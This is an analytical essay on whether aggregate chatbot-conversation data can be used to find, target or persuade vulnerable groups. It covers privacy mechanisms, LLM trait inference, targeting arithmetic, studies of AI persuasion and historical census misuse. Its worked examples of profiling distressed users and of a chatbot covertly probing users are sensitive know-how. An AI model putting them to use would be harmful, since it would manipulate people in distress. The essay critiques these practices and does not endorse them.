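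To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues add noise according to how strongly the published figure depends on the secret. They calculate how far the figure's expected value would move if the secret changed, and call the largest such shift Δ. For data that follow a bell curve, the variance of the noise is

σ² = (cΔ/ε)² − v, where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Here v is the smallest variance that the figure would still have if the secret were known. This natural variation already helps hide the secret, so if the result is negative, the figure needs no added noise. It also needs none if it is unrelated to the secret. For example, a provider could hide how many of its users are distressed and still publish exact statistics on programming, provided that the two are unrelated.

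A provider cannot hide the number of distressed users and also publish it. Suppose the provider wants to conceal whether the count is 10,000 or 20,000. Then Δ is 10,000 and v is zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 53,000, so the published count could easily be negative. No choice of noise can avoid this, because the provider wants to conceal the same fact that the analyst wants to know.

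Attribute privacy could therefore help a provider that already knows which facts to hide. It is hard to combine with a system such as Clio, which Anthropic built to find uses that nobody had predicted. The provider would have to list the sensitive traits and estimate how everything else relates to them before seeing the results.

### What an advertiser learns anyway

Advertising has the same problem. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (Hogan, Chator and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that sells meal kits to busy people. The company shows some of them an advertisement with a toddler and others the same advertisement without one. If the version with the toddler gets more clicks, the audience probably includes many parents. The company can then show parents two more versions and learn something else about them. The company needs only total clicks, and adding a little noise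 to the totals would not stop it.

Hogan and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable under a few basic assumptions. They assumed that relevant advertisements are more likely to appear and to get a response, that the system usually credits the right advertisement for a sale, and that its reports are good enough to compare two versions. Under these assumptions, any system that uses differential privacy with ε below 1 fails to provide attribute privacy for at least one trait of the audience.

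An advertiser can make up for the noise with a larger campaign. Suppose that, without noise, an advertiser could tell which of two descriptions fits its audience 83% of the time. Hogan and colleagues show that, with noise, it could still be right at least 77% of the time using a campaign less than 100/ε times as large, if the targeting is equally accurate. At ε = 0.5, an advertiser that needed 1,000 people without noise would need fewer than 200,000 with it. In their simulations, the relative effect of the noise shrank as campaigns grew, so the noise hinders small advertisers more than large ones.

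Audiences also differ from the populations that medical researchers study, because advertisers often choose them for a weakness. Hogan and colleagues cite real categories such as "receptive to emotional messaging" and "strugglers and strivers – credit reliant". An advertiser may also upload a list of people it already knows. Finding that members of a particular book club have an unusually high rate of cancer is more intrusive than finding that smokers do, because it reveals something about those specific people rather than about readers in general. OpenAI's minimum of 25,000 matches for customer lists would not prevent this, because a list that large can still reveal that a company's customers respond unusually well to offers of debt relief.

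Hogan and colleagues recommend that advertising systems consider how sensitive an audience is before reporting on it, and suggest attribute privacy as one way to protect selected traits. This could work for the meal-kit company if the protected trait were an illness that didn't affect which advertisement people preferred. But a lender whose advertisement appealed mainly to people in distress would get an almost useless report, because hiding the distress would also hide the clicks.

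## Whether a group pattern can be used to find its members

A lender who knows that distressed users often write about debt after midnight still has to find some of those users. Language models can now guess a good deal about people from chats with the names removed, and much simpler programs can do so from published counts. These guesses are often wrong about individuals, but an advertiser can profit from them even when they are too unreliable to use as evidence in court.

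### Guessing traits from scrubbed histories

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A model found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. More than half of those messages concerned work or education, habits, or mood. Only 1.5% revealed an age and 0.3% a gender, so people rarely state the traits a profiler might want.

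The researchers then used Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, to find and remove messages in which people described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as one beginning "As a single mother". The same model then guessed the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users from the messages it had not flagged.

Zaman and Garimella scored the guesses with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall:

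F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The model classified 237 people as women and was right about 181 of them, a precision of 0.76. It identified half of the 360 women in the sample, a recall of 0.50, so F1 was 0.61. For men, F1 was 0.84. The weighted F1 for gender, which averages these two scores in proportion to the number of people in each group, was 0.76.

| Trait | Always guessing the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
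|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The conventional classifier was trained on word counts, writing style and topics in other participants' histories. Llama had no such training and relied on what its earlier training had captured about how different people write. It still did better than the classifier on every trait, though only slightly on age. Someone who wants to sort people by a common trait may therefore not need to collect any examples first.

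The score for country probably overstates how much the model inferred. Brazilians often revealed their country by writing in Portuguese. In their introduction, Zaman and Garimella describe removing place names, but their account of the method suggests that they used the name detector only to study what people disclosed, and only on English messages. If place names remained, the model could sometimes have read the answer in the messages instead of inferring it.

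The model correctly identified the gender of 73% of users after reading the first 5% of their messages, and of 76% after reading all of them. The additional text helped more with country, where accuracy rose from 59% to 81%.

### Whom the model misread

The model classified 165 of the 360 women as men and gave no usable answer for another 14. It classified only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

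Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of the explanations the model had to give for its guesses and found four recurring assumptions: technical subjects suggested a man, technical skill suggested a Westerner, fluent English suggested an American, and modern interests suggested someone young. The model's errors on country fit this pattern, although a model's explanations don't always reflect its real reasons. Of about 200 wrong answers, 113 were the United States or Britain, where nobody in the sample lived. The model correctly identified 95% of the Indians but only 53% of the Pakistanis.

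Because of these errors, an advertiser looking for women would miss many who write about programming, and a swindler looking for people over 45 would have found none in this sample. The errors protect people from that kind of attention, but could also make them miss a useful offer or put them in the wrong group.

### Chats compared with searches and videos

Of the Indian participants, 212 also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. ChatGPT histories gave the best scores for age (0.54), education (0.78) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches worked best for gender (0.90) and income (0.62). YouTube searches worked best for religion (0.83), partly because people had searched for prayers and rituals.

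The voting result matters most for political targeting, but it is weak evidence. The model had to classify each person as a supporter of the ruling party, the main opposition or another party in India's 2024 general election. Zaman and Garimella do not report what a simple guess would have scored. If about two thirds of the participants had voted for the same party, naming that party every time would have matched the model's score of 0.52. The instructions for removing self-descriptions did not mention politics, so some users' stated views may have stayed in the text. Predictions from Google searches scored 0.46, and with only 212 people the difference could be due to chance.

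These traits do not include distress. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) cites 2019 medical research that used Facebook data to predict conditions including depression, psychosis and diabetes. A chatbot provider has longer and often more candid texts, so it could plausibly predict such conditions at least as well, but Zaman and Garimella did not test health predictions.

### A classifier made from noisy counts

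A program can also predict traits from statistics that differential privacy protects. Cormode (2010), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, a report that led to a conference paper the following year, did this with a simple method called naive Bayes. To guess a hidden trait s from visible traits t₁, t₂ and so on, the program calculates

Pr[s] × Pr[t₁ | s] × Pr[t₂ | s] × …

for each possible value of s and chooses the value with the highest result. All the probabilities come from counts, such as how many distressed people write at night.

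Suppose a provider has a million users, of whom 10,000 are distressed. It publishes counts showing that 40% of the distressed users write mostly after midnight, compared with 10% of the others, and that 30% mention a separation, compared with 3%. Multiplying the rates gives 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0012 for users who are distressed and do both, and 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.00297 for users who are not distressed and do both. The chance that someone who does both is distressed is therefore 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.00297), or 29%, up from 1% without these two clues.

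The method is called naive because it treats the clues as independent. If separated people tend to write at night whether or not they are distressed, 29% is too high. Adding noise to the counts, however, makes almost no difference. With two visible traits and ε = 1, each count would be off by about 2 on average, so 4,000 distressed users who write at night might appear as 4,002.

Cormode tested the method on two public surveys, one of about 31,000 adults and the other of about 10,000 internet users. The program guessed people's occupation, marital status or income from their other answers. Its accuracy fell only gradually as Cormode added more noise, and it still did better than trivial guessing at ε = 0.01, a far stricter privacy setting than most systems use. When the program was more than 80% confident in a guess, it was right up to 85% of the time. In the larger survey, it reached that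 confidence for about 1% of people when guessing occupation and 25% when guessing marital status. It was about as accurate for people whose answers had not contributed to the counts as for those whose answers had.

Cormode's program used survey data on traits such as age, sex and education, which an acquaintance, an employer or a data broker might know. But a pattern based on late-night chatbot messages is useful only to someone who can see when people write and what they say. An outsider with a published table would need a substitute, such as activity on a search engine or another app, and the pattern might not hold there.

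### Science or harm

As Cormode acknowledges, the result does not contradict the promise of differential privacy, because one person's record barely changes what the program learns. For that reason, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* treats the result as science, like the link between smoking and cancer.

Cormode replies that whether something counts as an attack depends on what the attacker gains. An attacker who becomes confident that Marta Reyes is distressed doesn't care whether her record was in the data. Cormode adds that an attacker would never pay millions of dollars for a large genetic study, but can use its published results for free.

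Whether those results give an attacker anything new depends on what the attacker already knows. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested this by having attackers try to pick out Hispanic patients from partial Texas hospital records. Some attackers had only a sample of similar records, while others could also inspect the inner workings of a model trained on the hospital data. With 5,000 similar records, 62% of the 100 patients an attacker was surest about were Hispanic without access to the model, and 64% with it. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 50%.

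The model was therefore of little use to an attacker who already knew the general pattern, but it doubled the success rate of one who did not. Training with differential privacy did not remove this risk, because the model mainly revealed the pattern. The smoking example is reassuring partly because people already know that smoking causes cancer. Few people outside a chatbot company know how distressed users write, so a model or detailed table that revealed this could let a lender identify such users when it couldn't before, even if it exposed none of the people in the data.

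Mühlhoff objects to a later step, applying a pattern to a person. He calls the distance between a statistic about a population and a decision about one person the "prediction gap", and regards crossing it as a bet. In his view, accuracy does not make the bet acceptable, and a wrong prediction can also violate someone's privacy if it could lead to unequal treatment.

Such predictions may not always involve a leap in logic. It may be sound to say that Marta has a 29% chance of being distressed, and the leap comes when somebody treats her as distressed because of it. An advertiser can avoid that leap by deciding that a 29% chance is worth the price of an advertisement. Mühlhoff's stronger point is about scale. Bank managers and doctors have always made guesses about people, but a company that has trained a model can apply it to millions of users at almost no extra cost.

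### Finding 10,000 people in a million

Suppose 1% of a provider's million users are distressed. A classifier recognizes 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

- Of the 10,000 distressed users, it flags 8,000 and misses 2,000.
- Of the 990,000 others, it flags 49,500.
- It flags 57,500 people in total, and 8,000 of them, or 14%, are distressed.

Most people on this list are not distressed, because distressed users are so few that 5% of everyone else far outnumbers them. Yet a person on the list is about 14 times as likely to be distressed as a user chosen at random.

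The list is accurate enough for advertising. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* gives the launch price of ChatGPT advertising as $60 per thousand views. At that price, showing one advertisement to all one million users would cost $60,000, or $6 for each distressed person reached. Showing it only to the people on the list would cost $3,450, or 43 cents for each distressed person reached. The other 49,500 people on the list would see an irrelevant advertisement and probably ignore it.

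Their clicks would then improve the list. If 2% of the distressed people clicked and only 0.2% of the others did, the lender would get 160 clicks from distressed people and 99 from others. About 62% of its visitors would be distressed, even though neither the lender nor the provider had checked anyone's condition. OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. At $4 a click, the lender would pay about $1,000 in total.

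Now suppose the group consists of dissidents and the police question everyone on the list. They would question 49,500 people who are not dissidents and miss 2,000 who are. To find the same 8,000 dissidents and have them make up 95% of the people questioned, the police would need a classifier that wrongly flagged only about one in 2,350 non-dissidents. The list would be even less accurate for a rarer group. If only 1,000 of the million users were dissidents, the original classifier would flag 50,750 people, and fewer than 2% of them would be dissidents.

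Cormode similarly compares a blackmailer, who can make a few false accusations before finding a victim, with the police, who may need much stronger grounds to get a warrant. The comparison depends on the police having to answer to someone for their mistakes. A government that wanted to intimidate people could find even an inaccurate list useful.

The 80% and 5% are invented, and real classifiers may do worse. Llama correctly identified 50% of the women in Zaman and Garimella's sample and misclassified 8% of the men as women. A classifier with those rates would flag about 85,000 of the million users in the example. About 6% of those flagged would be distressed, which is still six times the share among all users.

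A targeter who wants fewer mistakes can contact only the people the model is most confident about. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes instructions for a model to list as many personal attributes as it can infer from a conversation and give each a confidence score, from 0.9 or more for something the user clearly stated to 0.1–0.29 for speculation. If a stricter cut-off found only 20% of the distressed users but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, the list would shrink to 2,990 people, two thirds of them distressed. This works only if the scores are reliable. If a model gave high scores to wrong guesses about older people, for example, a higher cut-off would not remove those mistakes.

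### From the pattern back to people

Four methods can connect a pattern to people without revealing their names to the targeter. They differ in what someone has to store about each person.

| Method | What someone must store | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own accounts | Past conversations under an account or code | People with little history |
| Look-alike audience | Identifiers for a starting list, and profiles of other people | People unlike those on the list |
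| Advertising by topic | No personal history | People who do not raise the topic |
| Adaptive chatbot | Nothing beyond the current conversation | People who do not start or continue the conversation |

A provider can run a classifier on past conversations to flag accounts, then show those users a message the next time they are active. The US retailer Target did something similar with shopping records. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* describes how Target's analysts studied the purchases of customers who had signed up for its baby shower registry, then looked for similar purchases by other customers to work out who was probably pregnant. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* lists the current topic, past chats and earlier responses to advertisements among the things it uses to choose an advertisement.

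To build a look-alike audience, an advertiser gives an advertising platform the identifiers of people it has already found, and the platform searches its own records for people with similar characteristics. Wayturn, which recruits patients for medical studies, says in *Will digital ads work for my clinical trial* that the first 500 people with migraine might be hard to find but the next 2,000 are much easier. Wayturn sells this service and gives no error rates.

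A cluster of unnamed conversations cannot serve as the starting list, because it contains no identifiers that a platform could match. A lender could get around this by advertising to people who fit the cluster's description and using those who click, or leave their contact details, as the starting list. *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the advertising company StackAdapt can already show further advertisements on internet television and websites to people who saw one in ChatGPT. How StackAdapt matches these people is unexplained, and OpenAI says that advertisers receive only aggregate data.

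Advertising by topic needs no list of people, because users place themselves in the segment by what they ask. A ChatGPT user who declines personalized advertisements still gets ones that match the current topic, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. OpenAI also uses limited information, including general location and device type. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that interprets what a user wants across several messages.

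Published findings can help an advertiser choose a topic that stands in for a more sensitive one. In the invented sample of 250,000 conversations, a third of the 1,900 people who wanted help asking for time off work also mentioned trouble sleeping. A company that sells sleeping pills could ask to advertise in conversations about leave requests, without mentioning sleep or health. OpenAI's ban on advertisements near mental health topics should exclude Marta's conversation, since she mentions thoughts of suicide, but it may not exclude one in which an equally exhausted nurse asks only for a polite letter.

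An adaptive chatbot can look for members of the group as it talks. Suppose its instructions include the pattern that people who have recently separated and are worried about rent often want quick credit. At the start, the chance that it is talking to such a person is only 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. It asks a friendly question about housing and gets an answer that is ten times as common in the group as outside it. The odds rise to 10 to 99, or a 9% chance. A second answer that is equally telling, and independent of the first, raises the chance to about 50%.

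The chatbot does not need to identify the person or keep information about them afterwards. It can also recover from a wrong guess by changing the subject, so a false positive wastes only a question or two. A human salesperson can do the same, but not with thousands of people at once. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, announced a test in which people who click on an advertisement can talk to an AI agent that the business sponsors. Such an agent would be well suited to adapting in this way, though adapting may not make it more persuasive.

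If a provider deleted every conversation as soon as it ended, it could no longer search past chats for distressed users or use them to build look-alike audiences. Topic-based advertising and adaptive chatbots would still work, because both use what a person is saying at that moment. These methods are enough for a lender that wants to sell Marta a loan or a government that wants to discourage a dissident from protesting. To arrest the dissident, the government would also have to find out who was typing.

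## Whether persuadable users can be singled out and moved

Reaching the right people is useful to a lender or a political campaign only if it changes what they do. Researchers have found that language models can shift people's views considerably, but that telling a model about its audience adds little. Much of the fear about targeting rests on the belief that someone who knows which segment we belong to can write messages that work especially well on us. Researchers have tested this mostly on political opinions.

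### What makes someone persuadable

A person is persuadable by a message if they would think or act differently after seeing it than they would have without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. For a segment, though, a researcher can show the message to a random half of the members, withhold it from the rest and compare the averages:

effect on a segment = average outcome with the message − average outcome without it

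Suppose a lender runs this experiment on three segments of 10,000 people each and gets these invented results.

| Segment | Loans among 5,000 who saw the ad | Loans among 5,000 who did not | Loans due to the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People asking where to borrow | 500 | 490 | 10 |
| Distressed users who have not asked | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Other users | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The distressed users were far more persuadable than people asking where to borrow, though they borrowed much less often. About a tenth of the people asking where to borrow took out a loan, which would make them look like the best audience in any log, but nearly all of those borrowers would have taken out a loan anyway.

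A chat log records what people did but can't show what they would have done under other circumstances. A voter who asks a chatbot many questions may be open to persuasion, or may be a careful person whom no advertisement will sway. An experiment is a better way to find out than intuition. Stafford argues in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that people are bad at setting aside their own reaction to an advertisement when they guess how it will affect people unlike them.

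A provider that carries advertising could run the lender's experiment itself. It would need accounts, but not names, to divide people at random. The results would be six totals, and the noise added for differential privacy would barely change them.

The experiment shows whom to reach, which is a different matter from what to tell them. Tailoring a message helps only if different segments respond best to different messages:

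gain from tailoring = average effect when each segment gets its best message − average effect of the best single message

Suppose a campaign has equal numbers of young and old voters. Message A moves the young by 6 points and the old by 2, while message B moves them by 3 and 5. Sending either message to everyone moves voters by an average of 4 points, while sending A to the young and B to the old moves them by an average of 5.5. But if A worked better than B on both groups, the campaign would gain nothing from knowing anyone's age. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, note that a lot of earlier research had found that political messages sway people in broadly similar ways whatever their demographic traits.

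### Experiments before 2025

In 2023, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested political messages on members of the public to learn which worked best on whom. They then randomly divided more than 5,000 people into four groups. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, one group saw messages matched to their age, gender and party, another saw messages picked at random from the same set, and a third saw the single message that had done best in the earlier tests. The fourth, a control group, saw only plain facts.

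MIT News reports that matching messages to people on one trait was 70% more effective than showing everybody the best single message, but matching on several traits added nothing. A campaign could therefore get most of the benefit from a fact it may already have, such as party affiliation. The advantage varied a good deal between the two policies in the study and was smaller in a second experiment that imitated a different campaign situation.

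Other researchers matched messages to personality. Across seven small experiments with 1,788 participants in total, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to a psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small advantage for political advertisements that matched the reader's personality, equivalent to persuading about 2,500 more people in every 100,000. That figure is based on how persuasive people rated the advertisements, which does not establish that they changed their minds. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that warning people about the microtargeting did not remove the advantage.

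Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write the messages live, using what participants had just reported about themselves. Some people read a message of about 200 words tailored to one to nine of their real traits. Others read one tailored to false traits or the best general message GPT-4 could write. The table gives the change in support compared with a control group, in percentage points.

| Issue | Correct traits | False traits | General message |
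|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

The overall difference between the correctly tailored and the general messages could easily be due to chance, but on China and NATO the general message did significantly better. Messages based on nine traits were no more persuasive than messages based on one.

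A campaign that guesses traits from chats would do even worse, because some of its guesses would be wrong. If we take the averages at face value, a campaign that guessed right for three quarters of its audience would move opinion by 4.4 points, while sending everyone the general message would move it by 6.2.

People aged 46 or over were an exception, since the tailored messages persuaded them significantly more than they persuaded younger people. With so many subgroups to compare, that could be a fluke. The model Zaman and Garimella tested recognized none of the participants aged 45 or over, so if other models share this weakness, the difference would also be hard to exploit from chat histories alone.

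Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced the groups to stereotypes that put readers off. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they add that they never concluded personalization doesn't work, and that they expect studies with better models or methods to show an advantage.

### When the persuader can answer back

Unlike a printed message, a chatbot can respond to objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. The topics were American political and social questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

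GPT-4 with the profile raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no profile. Excluding ties, it was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time. GPT-4 without the profile raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Having a profile did not detectably help human debaters.

The 81.2% therefore combines the effect of the profile with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the profile isolates the profile's effect. The original article reported that difference as significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues disclosed a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The profile may have helped a lot or not at all, and about 150 debates per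 condition were too few to tell. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published a month after the correction, still attributes the full 81.2% to personalization.

The largest study of the question is much more precise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to talk to one of 19 language models, each instructed to change the person's mind on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. Others were trained using that information and nine further facts, including age, education, party and trust in AI.

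Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. None of the methods added more than one point in any of the studies. The average conversation moved opinion by about 9.4 points, so personalization accounts for roughly a twentieth of the effect. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison would need about 53,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

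Several methods that require no personal data increased persuasion more. A conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But with that instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the most persuasive version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

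A month later, between 36% and 42% of the change GPT-4o had produced remained. Participants were paid volunteers, but they could collect their fee after two turns, and they stayed for seven on average. It is less clear whether people would talk for as long with a chatbot that a campaign sent them.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the tailored message with. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts's tailored message looks very effective compared with one aimed at the wrong traits, but poor compared with the general one. The most useful comparison is with a campaign's best general message, since that is usually what it would send instead. Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring had an advantage over the best general message, perhaps because they chose messages by measuring responses rather than relying on a model's predictions of what a group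 would like.

The choice of traits matters too. A personality profile might suggest a tone that suits the reader, whereas it is hard to tell from age and party why someone opposes a policy. But the British models were given the participant's own explanation of their view, which is better than either, and still gained less than a point.

That gain may be small partly because a model without a profile can learn what it needs from the first few replies. But when Hackenburg and colleagues tested two strategies that made learning about people a priority, both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. In one, the model drew out the person's views and listened before arguing. In the other, it framed the position in terms of the audience's moral values. The adaptive chatbot of the previous section may therefore be better at working out who somebody is than at using that knowledge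 to persuade them.

Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing the argument that suits the listener could matter more under that limit than in a long conversation, where the model can try many arguments. However, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found shifts of 2.5 to 4 points in people's attitudes but no clear evidence that tailoring or dialogue persuaded people better than a single generic message.

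### Newer models and real histories

Models have improved greatly since these experiments, and so has their general ability to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared how persuasive Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were on the minimum wage. Comparisons like these measure how persuasive AI is, not how much it gains from knowing its audience. *Successive Training Stages* cannot isolate that gain either, because all its models wrote personalized messages.

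A better model might use personal data more effectively, or it might write such good general arguments that the data add even less. The kind of data could also matter. Salvi and colleagues and both of Hackenburg's studies relied on questionnaires, but a provider may hold months of conversations in which someone has described their fears, debts and quarrels. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studies the effects of personalizing language models over time, comes closer to this situation because in one condition the AI had access to a participant's previous chats. To find out how much such histories add, researchers would need to give the same persuader real long-term histories for a random half of its audience and measure how much each half's views changed. Until they do, 0.43 points is a good estimate of how much questionnaire data add, but it is doubtful as a guide to how much the data in Marta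 Reyes's account would add.

### One conversation in 10,000

Providers also publish counts that seem to identify persuadable people. In its October 2026 analysis of a week of conversations, Anthropic reported that about 0.01% of US conversations on its consumer app included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. If all 250,000 conversations in the sample were American, that would be about 25 conversations. Such conversations made up about one in 50 of those specifically about elections or voting.

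According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, ten times the October share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding when the question was about a judicial race or ballot measure. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), voters similarly describe using chatbots for races that the press barely covers.

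A campaign could use this to decide where to focus. If voters ask chatbots about judges because they can find little information elsewhere, a candidate for judge who publishes clear positions may supply much of what the chatbot repeats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that campaign strategists have started doing this by putting more material online in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. They do not need to know who is asking, because voters go to the chatbot themselves.

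The campaign could not use the figure to identify the people behind those 25 or so conversations, or to tell which way they were leaning or whether they were persuadable. Someone who asks whom to vote for may follow any reasonable answer, or may want support for a decision already made. The figure also leaves out people who seek help without asking whom to vote for. One West Virginia voter spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT and told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. A campaign would learn far more from that one conversation than from the percentage, but only the provider has it, and the provider also controls the chatbot's answers.

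### What a segment adds

Group-level chat data probably gives a persuader little extra help in wording a political message. Public polls already describe what each party's supporters think, tailoring a message to one trait seems to work about as well as tailoring it to nine, and a capable model can argue effectively with someone it knows nothing about. Rules that kept all findings from such data away from a campaign would make its messages only slightly less persuasive.

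The data can be more useful for choosing an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations moved people who initially disagreed by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for participants as a whole. This is partly because people who already agree have little room to move up the scale, but a campaign with a limited budget would still do better to talk to opponents. Chat data could show which subjects those opponents raise and when, particularly on local questions that no pollster has asked about. The campaign would still need an experiment to prove that a segment is persuadable.

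These experiments measured opinions, mostly among paid volunteers with no immediate stake in the answer. None tested whether an expensive loan could be sold to somebody in distress. A person who cannot pay the rent may badly want a loan that night, and a lender that can reach them then may need only an ordinary advertisement, without tailored wording.

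## What has happened to vulnerable and dissenting groups

Governments and companies used data about groups against their members long before chatbots existed. Official records or the organizations' own statements document some of these cases. Others rest on a whistleblower's allegations or on claims nobody has been able to check. In a few, the data could be used to harm a group, but nobody has shown that they were.

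### The 1940 census tables

During the Second World War, the US government used census tables to find Japanese Americans on the West Coast and remove them. The tables, from the 1940 census, counted people of "Japanese race" by city block. The Census Bureau began compiling information on where Japanese Americans lived within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, according to LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau helped make the Japanese American internment possible*. President Roosevelt signed the removal order in February 1942, and the government held some 120,000 people in camps.

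The tables didn't name anyone, but they showed which blocks to go to. To remove everyone of one ancestry, an army needs to know where they live and how many there are, and it doesn't have to choose between individuals. A federal commission later found that the government had removed people "without individual review or any probative evidence against them". The tables made the removal easier to carry out but didn't cause it; the commission blamed the decision on racial prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

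In *Discussion*, a 2006 journal article about the bureau's wartime conduct, Anderson and Seltzer call such tables "meso data", meaning counts for areas so small that someone can use them to locate and target a vulnerable group. They distinguish these tables from national or regional totals, which are much safer, and from records about individuals, which confidentiality law has traditionally protected. The law was less clear about the tables. The 1929 census act barred anyone from using the information to the detriment of the "person or persons" it concerned. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* includes the argument that this did not cover harm to a group, as long as the tables identified no individual.

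The size of the group did not protect its members, because the geographical detail exposed them. The random noise used in differential privacy could have hidden a single Japanese American resident on a block, but a block with 40 would still have stood out. Geographical detail matters in findings from chatbots too. If a provider reports that many users ask about joining protests, the police learn little about where to look. A breakdown of those users by town and week would be much closer to a block table.

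In a separate episode, the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people in the Washington, D.C., area, according to documents that Anderson and Seltzer released in 2007 and that the Los Angeles Times reported on in *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data* (2007). The Secret Service requested the records in August 1943, more than a year after the removals on the West Coast began, so this disclosure cannot explain the removals.

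It was also legal. In 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence had proposed opening individual census records to investigators, and the bureau's director helped defeat the plan. His successor, J.C. Capt, campaigned for a similar change. In January 1942 he told an advisory committee that if the defence authorities wanted names, he would give them "further means of checking individuals", and Congress approved the change that March. People had answered the 1940 census relying on a promise of confidentiality that lasted only two more years, and their answers were still on file when it ended.

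The bureau apologized in 2000 for sharing the aggregate data. In 2003 it gave the Department of Homeland Security tables from the 2000 census showing Arab Americans by ancestry and postcode. The department said it wanted to know which languages to use on airport signs, an explanation Anderson and Seltzer dismiss as absurd. The handover is documented, but they say its real purpose is unknown, so it is only possible that the tables were used to target Arab Americans.

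### Requests for monitoring tools

Several of OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned describe people apparently working for Chinese authorities who asked for help watching dissenters or minorities. OpenAI has documented the requests, but it chooses which cases to publish and uses them to argue for what it calls "democratic AI". Whether anyone used the surveillance tools is mostly unconfirmed.

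GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes an early case that appeared in February 2025, in which people used OpenAI's models to fix a tool's code and write descriptions for sales pitches. They claimed the tool sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes two more projects. One user asked ChatGPT for promotional material for a "probe" that could supposedly scan six social media platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning when certain people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, were travelling. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government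 body had used either tool.

In June 2026, OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* reported a request for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk notifications. The model replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it.

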